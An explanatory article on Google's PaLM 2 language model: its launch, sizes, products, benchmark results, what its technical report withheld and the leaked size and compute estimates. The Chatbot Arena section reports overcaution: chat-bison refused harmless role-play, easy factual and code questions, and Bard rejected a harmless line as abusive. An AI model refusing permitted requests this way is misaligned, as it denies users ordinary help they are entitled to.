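# PaLM 2: Google's 2023 language model and what its technical report left out

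## What PaLM 2 was and where Google used it

PaLM 2 is a family of large language models that Google announced on 10 May 2023 at I/O, its yearly developer conference. It succeeded PaLM, the Pathways Language Model of 2022, and for about seven months it powered Bard, Google's chatbot competitor to ChatGPT. PaLM 2 models also drafted text in Gmail and Google Docs, and outside developers could use some of them through Google's cloud service. Google began replacing PaLM 2 with Gemini in December 2023. The company published many test scores for PaLM 2 but not its size, which the press learned from internal documents within a week.

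A language model is a program that continues text. When Bard opened, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called such a model a "prediction engine" that responds to a prompt by picking likely next words one at a time. It doesn't always pick the most likely word, because that would make its replies uncreative. More precisely, it picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the model's size. Training runs the model over large amounts of text and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions of the next token. The largest version of the first PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token,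 which for this model gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

### From LaMDA to PaLM 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and it drew worldwide attention within weeks. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but kept in-house. Its executives told staff that a public chatbot might spread false information and that they had preferred to wait. *Google Rolls Out Access to LLMs, Text-to-Image, Generative Code, and More*, an article in the industry newsletter Synthedia, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai issued a "code red" in December 2022 and that Google planned to release at least 20 generative AI products in 2023. Pichai later denied issuing the alert.

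Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In a demonstration, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's shares fell about 8 percent. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one ChatGPT had started with. Bard opened a week later, on 21 March, to users in the United States and Britain who signed up for it. It ran on what Hsiao and Collins described as "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", a model Google had first shown almost two years earlier.

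One possible reason Google didn't use the much larger PaLM is that it had deactivated the model in late 2022 to free computing resources for PaLM 2. This account comes from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), whose author was a researcher at Google in 2022 and used both models there. It is one person's recollection, and it seems to conflict with the limited PaLM service that Google opened to selected outsiders in March 2023, though a smaller PaLM may have been enough for that service.

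Google's announcement of 10 May, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), claimed three improvements over the first PaLM and attributed each to the training text. Google had trained the new models on more multilingual text, covering over 100 languages. It attributed better reasoning to the inclusion of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical expressions. It had also added a large quantity of public source code, in common languages such as Python and rarer ones such as Fortran and Verilog.

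TechCrunch reported on launch day that Google gave no parameter counts, and that the only technical details it provided were the software library (JAX) and the type of Google chip (TPU v4) used for the models. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the press that "parameter count is not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities" of a model, and that people should judge models by using them. TechCrunch had not been able to try PaLM 2 before the launch. Google also said in the launch announcement that it was already training the successor, Gemini.

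### Four sizes, two sets of names

Google announced that PaLM 2 would come in four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn from smallest to largest. The announcement described only Gecko, which Google said was light enough to run on a phone and fast enough for interactive use there, even offline. 9to5Google (2023) reported that Google had measured Gecko at 20 tokens per second on "the latest phones", without naming any, and TechCrunch reported that the company would not commit to a release date.

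Outsiders had narrower access to PaLM 2. The launch dates in the table come from Google Cloud's *Release notes archive*, which runs to March 2024, and the end dates come from Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*. A preview is a trial release, and a general release is one that Google supported for everyday commercial use.

| Size | Model and purpose | Preview | General release | End of service |
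|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | textembedding-gecko: turns text into numbers for search and sorting | 10 May 2023 | 7 June 2023 | 21 April 2025 (later versions: 24 May 2025) |
| Gecko | code-gecko: completes lines of code | 7 June 2023 | 29 June 2023 | 21 April 2025 |
| Otter | none | – | – | – |
| Bison | text-bison: general text | 10 May 2023 | 7 June 2023 | 21 April 2025 |
| Bison | chat-bison: conversation | 10 May 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 21 April 2025 |
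| Bison | code-bison and codechat-bison: writing and discussing code | 7 June 2023 | 29 June 2023 | no date in the table of retired models |
| Unicorn | text-unicorn: complex reasoning tasks | – | 30 November 2023 | no date in the table of retired models |

The Gecko that developers got, textembedding-gecko, returns a list of 768 numbers for a passage of text, as the programmer Willison (2023) noted two days after the launch. It generates no text, so it was not the conversational phone model that Google had announced. Unicorn reached customers more than six months after the launch, six days before Google announced Gemini. Until then, an outsider who tested "PaLM 2" through Google's developer services was testing Bison, which Google's guide for developers, *PaLM 2 models*, described as the "Most capable PaLM 2 model size" without mentioning Unicorn. Researchers eventually got access to Unicorn.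 *PhyloLM* (2024), a study that traces family relations among language models, lists text-unicorn next to four Bison models, with a question mark for the size of all five.

Otter did exist. P S, Nair and colleagues (2024) compared it with a pair of coupled PaLM 2 models in *Tandem Transformers for Inference Efficient LLMs*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. In the pair, Bison processed the prompt and Gecko wrote the reply a few tokens at a time, with access to Bison's internal representation of the text so far. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, the pair scored 3% below Bison, 0.2% below Otter and 16% above Gecko, so Otter scored close to Bison and far above Gecko. The paper confirms the order of the three sizes but gives no parameter counts.

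In its technical report (a developer's own document on a model, published without journal review), Google also sorted PaLM 2 into small, medium and large, which research papers write as PaLM 2-S, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), for instance, calls one of its test models PaLM 2-M and gives no animal name. The launch announcement, developer guide and cloud release notes don't match the letters to the animals, and size order alone doesn't settle it because there are three letters and four animals. Pairing L with Unicorn is reasonable if the two lists cover the same models, since each is the largest, but S and M could each match more than one of Gecko, Otter and Bison. This matters when reading the scores because most of the ones Google published are for PaLM 2-L, while the model developers could call for most of 2023 was Bison.

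### The products

Google said that over 25 of its products and features ran on PaLM 2, the most visible being Bard. In *What's ahead for Bard*, a post for the I/O conference, Google wrote that it had "recently moved Bard to PaLM 2" and credited the change with better mathematics, reasoning and coding. At the same time, it dropped Bard's waitlist and added support for Japanese and Korean.

Google does not appear to have said which size of PaLM 2 ran Bard. The launch announcement lists the four sizes and says that Bard uses PaLM 2, but does not connect the two. Google had earlier run Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA rather than its largest model, but that does not show which size of PaLM 2 it used in May. Tests of Bard in 2023 therefore measured some PaLM 2 model together with the product's own additions, and nobody outside Google can attribute the results to Bison or Unicorn.

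PaLM 2 helped users of Workspace, Google's office suite, write in Gmail and Docs and organise tables in Sheets. Duet AI for Google Cloud assisted programmers and people who manage cloud systems. TechTarget's *Google teases generative AI expansion within its own cloud* said that Duet AI overlapped heavily with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming aid, and that its coding features came from Codey, the code-writing version of PaLM 2.

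Developers could use PaLM 2 through two services. The simpler one was the PaLM API, which let a program send text to the model and get text back. Google had run it as a private trial since March. On 11 May, James and Tokumine (2023) announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* that it now ran on PaLM 2 and that developers in the United States could sign up to test it for free. They quoted speeds of 75 tokens per second or more and listed among the early users the restaurant chain Wendy's, which used the service to match customers' spoken orders to its menu. The other service was Vertex AI, Google Cloud's paid platform for businesses, where customers could also tune the models on their own data. By September 2023, Google Cloud was charging $0.0005 per 1,000 characters for text-bison.

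Google's developer guide listed the model's knowledge cut-off as mid-2021, but the Google Cloud documentation that Willison read in May 2023 dated the Bison models' training data "up to Feb 2023". The guide also listed English as the only supported language, although Google had introduced the model as covering more than 100. Vertex AI added support for Spanish, Korean, Hindi and Chinese in July.

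Google also trained two specialised versions. Med-PaLM 2 answered medical questions and summarised medical texts, and Google called it the first large language model to perform at "expert" level on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google planned to open it to a small group of cloud customers later that summer to look for safe uses, and was adding the ability to read X-rays and mammograms. Sec-PaLM, trained on security material and available through Google Cloud, explained what suspicious scripts do and helped analysts decide which ones were real threats. In its announcement, Google called Sec-PaLM "a potential leap" for cybersecurity analysis but gave no measurements of its performance.

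### Replacement by Gemini

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 and put a tuned version of Gemini Pro, the middle of its three sizes, into Bard. A week later Google Cloud offered Gemini Pro to Vertex AI customers as a preview, with a guide to moving from the PaLM API. On 8 February 2024 Google renamed Bard to Gemini and brought the Duet AI brand under the same name.

Google was still using PaLM 2 behind the scenes in 2024. On 27 June that year, Google Translate added 110 languages, its largest expansion up to then. In *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, Caswell (2024), an engineer on the Translate team, credited PaLM 2 with making the expansion possible. The new languages have more than 614 million speakers, about 8 percent of the world's population, and roughly a quarter of the languages come from Africa. Caswell explained that the model helped most with closely related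 languages, such as Awadhi and Marwadi, which resemble Hindi, or the French-based creoles of Mauritius and the Seychelles.

Google closed the developer services in stages. TechRadar's *The party is over for developers looking for AI freebies* reported that Google had deprecated the PaLM API in February 2024, meaning it had warned that the service would end. Google shut the API down on 15 August 2024, in a notice that explicitly excluded Vertex AI (Google, 2024). On Vertex AI, text-bison, chat-bison and code-gecko remained available until 21 April 2025, when Google Cloud retired them along with the first two versions of textembedding-gecko and directed users of the text and chat models to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The last Gecko embedding models were due to be retired on 24 May 2025.

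## What Google claimed PaLM 2 could do and what tests found

When Google launched PaLM 2 in May 2023, it claimed that the model handled more than 100 languages and had become much better at understanding, writing and translating idioms, poems and riddles. Google also said that PaLM 2 passed advanced language exams at the "mastery" level. It claimed that the model was better than the first PaLM at logic, common sense reasoning and mathematics. It also said that PaLM 2 wrote better code, excelled at Python and JavaScript, and could write less common programming languages such as Prolog. The announcement gave no test scores for these claims and didn't name the exams or the languages they tested.

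Google's product page, *PaLM 2*, went a little further by naming tests. They were WinoGrande, in which a model works out which noun a pronoun refers to; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; and three summarisation tests (XSum, WikiLingua and XLSum). According to the page, PaLM 2 achieved state-of-the-art results on reasoning tests, did significantly better than the first PaLM on multilingual ones, and translated better than both PaLM and Google Translate in languages such as Portuguese and Chinese. None of the named tests measures programming, and the page argues only that a model trained on a lot of source code will be good at writing it.

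The technology magazine New Atlas (2023), drawing on the technical report at the launch, judged that PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 on selected benchmarks but the gains looked "incremental rather than revolutionary".

### Google's scores for PaLM 2-L

*Gemini* (2023), a technical report that Google's Gemini Team released that December, compares PaLM 2's successors with GPT-4, several other models and PaLM 2-L, the largest version of PaLM 2. Google had little reason to exaggerate PaLM 2's scores by then, since it wanted to show how much Gemini had improved on them. In the table below, "5-shot" means the prompt contains five solved examples before the question, and "0-shot" means it contains none.

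| Test | What it measures | PaLM 2-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 78.4% (5-shot) | 86.4% (5-shot) |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics problems | 80.0% (5-shot) | 92.0% (extra training, then 5-shot with written-out reasoning) |
| MATH | competition mathematics problems | 34.4% (4-shot) | 52.9% (4-shot) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks | 77.7% (3-shot) | 83.1% (3-shot) |
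| HellaSwag | common-sense multiple choice | 86.8% (10-shot) | 95.3% (10-shot) |
| DROP | reading comprehension with arithmetic | 82.0 (variable) | 80.9 (3-shot) |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | no score | 67.0% (0-shot) |
| WMT23 | translation, scored by a program that compares it with a human version | 72.7 (1-shot) | 73.8 (1-shot) |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems translated into other languages | 74.7% (8-shot) | 74.5% (8-shot) |
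| WikiLingua | summaries in many languages | 50.4 (3-shot) | no score |

PaLM 2-L's strongest results were on the multilingual tests. It matched GPT-4 on MGSM, where its 0.2-point lead was too small to be meaningful, and came within about a point of GPT-4 in translation. On WikiLingua it beat even Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, by 50.4 to 48.9, though Google gave Ultra five examples and PaLM 2-L three. The Gemini Team also tested translation to and from four languages with very little written material, including Quechua and North Ndebele. PaLM 2-L scored 25.3 on that test, second to Gemini Ultra's 27.0.

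GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was well ahead of PaLM 2 on tests of English-language reasoning. It scored 5.4 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard and 18.5 points higher on MATH, where both models saw the same number of examples. These results don't contradict Google's claim that PaLM 2 reasoned better than its predecessor.

The table gives no PaLM 2-L score for either programming test, HumanEval or Natural2Code. Google wrote the Python tasks in Natural2Code itself so that no model could have seen them on the web.

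### Why the prompting matters

Three rows of the table need care because GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L worked under different conditions. The clearest case is GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 92.0% after extra training and wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Its 12-point lead over PaLM 2-L therefore reflects differences in both model and method, which can't be separated using the published numbers. PaLM 2-L's lead on DROP has a similar problem because the number of examples varied for only one of the models. The HumanEval row has no comparable scores for the two models.

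Google's MMLU results for Gemini Ultra show how much the prompting method can affect a score. With five examples and a direct answer, Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google then had Ultra reason through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, Google used their answer; otherwise it used the model's single most likely direct answer. Ultra's score rose to 90.04%. GPT-4 gained less from the same method and reached 87.29%, which put it behind Ultra.

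The ranking of PaLM 2-L and Gemini Pro, which replaced PaLM 2 in Bard, also depends on how Gemini Pro is tested. Gemini Pro scored 79.13% on MMLU with eight attempts per question, slightly above the 78.4% PaLM 2-L scored with a 5-shot prompt. With the same 5-shot prompt, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%, 6.6 points below PaLM 2-L.

Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, point out that scores can change a lot with the wording of the instructions and the choice of solved examples, and that developers often publish too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

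### Chatbot Arena

*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), published on 25 May, two weeks after the launch, reported a less flattering result from outside testers. LMSYS Org, a research group, ran a website where visitors typed any question, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots, and voted for the better one. The group added chat-bison, the chat-tuned Bison model, through Google Cloud. In about two weeks, chat-bison faced 16 other chatbots in some 1,800 of these comparisons. The full leaderboard used 27,000 votes cast between 24 April and 22 May.

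LMSYS Org turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each model has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. If the opponent's rating is higher by d points, a model's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Chat-bison had a rating of 1042 and GPT-4 had 1225, a gap of 183 points. Since 10^(183/400) is about 2.87, the expected score is 1 / 3.87, or about 26%. Chat-bison could expect to win roughly one battle in four against GPT-4.

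That put chat-bison sixth of 17. GPT-4, two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo were all at least 100 points ahead. Vicuna-13B was just above chat-bison, at 1054. LMSYS Org had made Vicuna-13B by training Meta's LLaMA, a much smaller model than the first PaLM, on conversations that users had shared. LMSYS Org called the 12-point difference nearly a tie. Chat-bison won 53% of its direct battles against Vicuna-13B, though the ratings predict about 48%. Its losses to weaker opponents lowered its rating. Chatbots outside the top four beat it in 21.6% of all its battles, compared with 12.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

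Refusals were part of the reason. By LMSYS Org's rough estimate, chat-bison lost 20.9% of its battles because it declined to answer, and 30.8% against chatbots outside the top four, though the wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all battles or only of the lost ones. It turned down many role-play requests, including harmless ones such as imitating a Linux terminal, and sometimes easy, uncontroversial factual questions. It also tended to refuse questions that contained code, and it failed some entry-level reasoning problems that other chatbots solved.

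Chat-bison did worse still in other languages, ranking 16th of 17 models on non-English conversations. It often gave no answer to questions in Chinese, Spanish or Hebrew, and LMSYS Org could not reproduce several of the multilingual examples in Google's technical report.

LMSYS Org gave a caveat about its own method. Casual users are more likely to punish a chatbot for refusing than for an answer that is subtly wrong, so a cautious model loses votes that an expert judge might have given it. Visitors to the site also seldom ask hard questions, and they often can't tell which answer to a hard question is right. I would not discount the refusals on that account, however: 

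a person who asks an easy factual question and gets no answer has a real complaint.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023), a June follow-up from the same project, used a fixed set of questions as well as votes. After 42,000 votes, chat-bison's rating was almost unchanged at 1038. The new test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Chat-bison scored 6.40, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99, so chat-bison's low Arena rating was not just due to impatient voters. GPT-4's own score deserves some caution because it was grading itself, but that doesn't affect the tie between chat-bison and Vicuna-13B.

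### Tests in other languages

The non-English result was poor because Vertex AI, the service LMSYS Org used, did not support languages other than English until July. At a conference in August, Google announced 38 languages for public use on Vertex AI and another 100 in a private trial, according to TechRepublic's *Google Cloud Next ‘23* (2023). The simpler PaLM API seems never to have supported other languages. Google's *Available languages*, a help page from the Gemini period, lists 38 languages for Gemini but says that the PaLM API "supports only English".

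Results improved where Google had added support. After Chinese became generally available, the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, tested PaLM on a Chinese government speech. *More Experiments With LLM Translation* describes the translation as strong and highly fluent. For another post with the same title, GDELT used two paragraphs from an ordinary Chinese news article. PaLM's translations were about as good as GPT-3.5's when it produced them, but it refused in 6 of 11 attempts.

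The broadest independent comparison was *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. It compared PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and other models on 22 datasets in 83 languages. PaLM 2 came first on XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), PAWS-X (whether two sentences mean the same) and UDPOS (the part of speech of each word), but GPT-4 led on more datasets. PaLM 2 was far behind both GPT models tested at choosing the right ending for a short story, and it did poorly at answering questions about a passage in Arabic or Chinese. Ahuja and colleagues left it out of a translation test for Indian languages because it didn't support most of them, and out of a test in African languages because it supported only Swahili among them.

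Some of these scores may reflect memory rather than skill, because a model can do well on a test if it saw the questions during training. To check, Ahuja and colleagues had each model write three altered versions of a test item and then pick the version it preferred from those three and the original. A model that picks the original far more often than chance has probably seen it before. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both showed strong signs of this on four of the five datasets checked, and the signs were stronger for GPT-4. The exception was UDPOS, so that is the least likely of PaLM 2's three wins to come from memory. But UDPOS tests labelling parts of speech, which is very different from translating poems and riddles.

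Kadaoui, Magdy and colleagues (2023), in *TARJAMAT*, avoided the problem by preparing new material. They collected 200 sentences in each of ten varieties of Arabic, had people translate them into English, and compared these translations with those from the 13 July 2023 version of Bard, which ran on PaLM 2. Their main measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with the human one. Bard's first draft averaged 20.47, compared with 21.77 for ChatGPT, 22.29 for Google Translate and 23.12 for GPT-4.

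These averages combine opposite results for standard and spoken Arabic. On Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, Google Translate scored 66.01 and Bard 37.23. On the eight spoken dialects alone, Bard was ahead by 19.40 to 17.82. Google had claimed to outdo its own translation service in languages "like Portuguese and Chinese", so the Arabic results don't refute the claim, but they show that the improvement didn't extend to every language.

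Kadaoui and colleagues also found that Bard often failed to follow their instructions. Its most common error was translating a dialect into Modern Standard Arabic instead of English, and the next most common was giving no translation. In one case it rejected a harmless line from a television series as abusive. They used Bard through its website, so the product's filters may have caused some of these failures.

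### The model Google reported and the models it offered

Google's scores and the Arena result can both be right because they are for different models. The Gemini tables give figures for PaLM 2-L, while LMSYS Org tested chat-bison. Bison was one size below Unicorn, the largest, which outside developers could not yet use.

The versions differed in more than size. Paige Bailey, the lead product manager for PaLM 2, said in Cognitive Revolution's interview *Google’s PaLM-2 with Paige Bailey* that after the main training, Google trained the model further on instructions so that it could answer a question without solved examples in the prompt. She said each product team then decided how its own version should behave. A tendency to refuse questions probably comes from these later stages, and a 5-shot exam would hardly reveal it. Mai and Liang add that Google ran the tests in the PaLM 2 technical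 report on versions of the model that outside researchers could not use.

The tasks also differed. MMLU and GSM8K questions have short answers that are right or wrong, while visitors to Chatbot Arena asked whatever they liked and voted on the whole reply.

A fairer check became possible once Unicorn was on sale. Stanford's HELM project tests many models with the same published prompts. In May 2024 Mai and Liang reported that Unicorn scored 78.6% across all 57 subjects of MMLU, with five examples per subject. Google's Gemini tables list 78.4% for PaLM 2-L. The close match is good evidence for Google's figure if Unicorn and PaLM 2-L are the same model or closely related, which seems likely.

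Mai and Liang compared Unicorn, Google's largest PaLM 2 model, with a higher figure, 81.2%, which they list as the developer's reported score. A differently tuned version or a different prompt could explain why this figure is higher. Even against 81.2%, Unicorn fell short by only 2.6 points, less than the 4.0 points by which GPT-4 fell short of its own reported score. With HELM's prompts, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, which put it 3.8 points ahead of Unicorn, about half the 8-point lead in Google's own table.

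HELM had tested both sizes in December 2023 on a shorter set of tasks. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) called PaLM 2 "competitive" and ranked GPT-4 first. Bison, the smaller model, had the best score of all the models at answering Google search queries from a supplied Wikipedia passage. Its poor showing in the Arena is therefore better evidence about chat-bison as a conversational product than about Bison's ability to find an answer in a text. Liang and colleagues also warn that their scoring is strict about format, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer with too many words around it.

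The coding claim is the hardest to judge from these tests. HELM Lite has no programming task. Chat-bison's refusals of programming questions count against it as a general assistant, but Google released separate Bison models for code in June 2023, after the Arena study.

Other developers' models soon passed the MMLU score. In the HELM results of May 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone could download, 79.3%, slightly above Unicorn.

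## What the report withheld and what the leaked figures imply

Google's technical report on PaLM 2 runs to 92 pages, most of them about benchmark scores and, in general terms, the training data. Google explained what was missing in one table entry in an appendix, which ZDNET quoted in *Google follows OpenAI in saying almost nothing about its new PaLM 2* (2023). According to the entry, the models come in small, medium and large variants built from stacked Transformer layers, and "Further details of model size and architecture are withheld from external publication." Nearly every large language model uses the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so naming it reveals very little about PaLM 2's design.

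Google had disclosed much more about the first PaLM a year earlier. The second sentence of that paper's abstract, reprinted in Park's *Model* (2023), gave the model's size as 540 billion parameters. The paper also gave the amount of training text, 780 billion tokens, and described the new techniques in several hundred words. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, according to Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances* (2023).

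### What Google disclosed

On launch day, Willison posted the PaLM 2 report's paragraph about PaLM 2-L, the largest PaLM 2 model, which is "significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but uses more training compute". *Compute-intensive models*, a table by the research group Epoch AI, reproduces the report's abstract and some passages on design and data. A forum post, also titled *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, contains a reader's notes on other points. The table below combines these sources with Google's product page and launch coverage.

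| Subject | What Google disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | stacked Transformer layers; a mixture of training tasks | further details of the architecture |
| Model size | PaLM 2-L is "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM | the parameter count of every version |
| Amount of training text | "significantly larger" than PaLM's | the token count |
| Kinds of text | web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations, with a higher share of non-English text than in earlier models | the names of the sources |
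| Hardware | TPU v4 chips and the JAX software library | the number of chips and the training time |
| Training compute | more than PaLM's | the total |
| Context window (how much text the model can take in at once) | longer than before | the length, though Google's page for developers gave 8,000 tokens |

In the report's abstract, Google compared PaLM 2's mixture of training tasks to UL2, one of its earlier methods. A model trained this way learns both to continue a text and to fill in missing stretches of it. Google didn't publish enough about the mixture for anyone to reproduce it.

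On its product page, Google added that the training data included parallel text (the same passage in two or more languages), which helps a model learn to translate. Google also said it had removed duplicate documents to reduce memorisation and had shared an analysis of how the data represents people. These details do not identify any book collection or website.

The two most useful missing numbers are the parameter count and the token count, because anyone who has both can estimate the training compute.

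### The leak

According to internal documents that CNBC reported on 16 May 2023, six days after the launch, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI converts the token count to about 2.7 trillion words. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* compares the leaked figures with those for the first PaLM. On these figures, PaLM 2 had 37% fewer parameters and 4.6 times as much training text. Google does not appear to have confirmed either the parameter count or the token count.

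Google had said that the model was smaller, and its technical report described the training text as larger. The leak is consistent with both statements. *Computing* treated the leak as casting doubt on a claim by Google to have used less training data, but that seems to be a misunderstanding.

CNBC did not say which size of PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters. People usually assume, with fairly good reason, that it was PaLM 2-L. If the medium model had 340 billion, PaLM 2-L would have to have between 340 and 540 billion, and Google could hardly have called a model near the top of that range "significantly smaller" than PaLM. The 3.6 trillion tokens are less certain to belong to the same model, since Google may have trained the different sizes on different amounts of text.

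Leaks from inside Google had been accurate that month. Just before the launch, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief described an internal document that called the coming model PaLM 2, gave its in-house name as "Unified Language Model" and mentioned more than 100 languages. Google confirmed the public name and the number of languages within days. The in-house name probably explains why lawyers in a copyright case against Google later listed the model as "ULM/PaLM 2". The accuracy of these details is only weak support for CNBC's numbers, which the newsletter did not mention.

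### How much compute the figures imply

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token has a simple basis. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute, the rule is C ≈ 6ND, and the leaked figures give:

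PaLM 2: 6 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That compute estimate is about 2.9 times PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which fits Google's statement that PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM but used more training compute. This is an easy test to pass, however, because a 340-billion-parameter model would use more compute than PaLM if trained on more than about 1.24 trillion tokens.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token. Some models, including Google's GLaM of 2021, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Google withheld the details that would show whether PaLM 2 does the same. If it does, the true figure is lower. The rule also requires the number of tokens the model processed, counting repeats. If 3.6 trillion was the size of the text collection and Google trained PaLM 2 on it more than once,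 the true figure is higher.

Meta's Llama 3 70B gives some idea of how large such errors can be. Meta published the model's size, the amount of training text and the hours its chips ran, so Epoch AI could estimate the compute in two ways. The six-operations rule gave 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying the chip hours by each chip's peak speed and by the assumed share of that speed Meta achieved in practice gave 9.8 × 10²⁴, more than 50% higher. Nobody outside Google can make the second estimate for PaLM 2, because Google named the type of chip but not how many it used or for how long.

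That uncertainty affects whether PaLM 2 exceeds a legal threshold that came later. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM 2's estimated 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 73% of that threshold. An underestimate as large as the gap between the two Llama 3 estimates would put the true figure at about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. GPT-4 probably exceeded it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times PaLM 2's figure, with a plausible range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

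### Compute-optimal scaling

Google credited part of PaLM 2's improvement to compute-optimal scaling, which means choosing the model's size and the amount of training text together to get the best model from a fixed compute budget. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only on less text. The best size is between a very large model, whose parameters are poorly adjusted because it is trained on little text, and a very small one, which can't make use of all its training text. On its product page, Google describes the principle as scaling size and text "in proportion to each other", so a developer with four times the compute would double both.

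Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out the best-known rule for matching a model's size to the amount of its training text in 2022. People call it the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind built to test it, and usually state it as about 20 tokens per parameter. By this standard, PaLM was far too large for its training text, at 1.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM 2's leaked figures give 10.6, about half of what the rule recommends.

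To find the size that the rule would recommend for PaLM 2's budget, put D = 20N into the compute formula:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C / 120).

For 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this comes to about 247 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens. The next table compares that split with the leaked one. It also includes Llama 3 70B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, two later models whose developers published their sizes and token counts. Nemotron-4 340B happens to match PaLM 2's leaked parameter count.

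| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM 2, leaked figures (2023) | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 10.6 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Same compute under the Chinchilla rule | 247 billion | 4.9 trillion | 20 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
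| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

If the leak is right, PaLM 2 was 37% larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends and was trained on 27% less text. Although Google advertised compute-optimal scaling, this mismatch is only weak evidence that one of the leaked numbers is wrong. A model's quality changes slowly around the best split of compute between model size and training text, so a developer loses little by missing it by a third. PaLM missed it by much more. Under the same rule, its compute would have suited about 145 billion parameters, so it was 3.7 times too large.

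According to ZDNET, the PaLM 2 researchers also ran their own scaling experiments, which confirmed the general idea of Hoffmann's work at DeepMind but gave slightly different results. The forum notes describe PaLM 2 as following Chinchilla scaling "closely". A ratio of 20 was therefore never an exact target. The real ratio also isn't 10.6 if the two leaked numbers describe different models, or if Google trained on the text more than once.

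The leaked figures give PaLM 2 more parameters and less training text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Serving costs don't explain this gap, although Google named lower serving costs as a benefit of PaLM 2's smaller size. A larger model costs more to run for every reply, so a developer worried about serving costs would choose fewer parameters than the rule recommends and train on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B. Google may have run short of text it considered good enough, but that is a guess.

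Without the leak, outsiders could say much less about PaLM 2-L's size. If Google had followed the 20-token rule exactly, the model would have needed more than 145 billion parameters to use more compute than PaLM. Google also said it was smaller than PaLM, which had 540 billion. The leaked figure of 340 billion falls within this wide range. If that figure is correct and the ratio was 20, Google would have used 6.8 trillion tokens and about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

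### Later evidence on the size

Epoch AI's database entry for PaLM 2 lists 340 billion parameters and 7.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its notes cite CNBC for the parameter and token counts, and the compute figure is calculated from those counts as above, so the entry doesn't independently confirm the leak. Epoch AI rates the entry "Likely", but gives "Confident" to Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers published the numbers.

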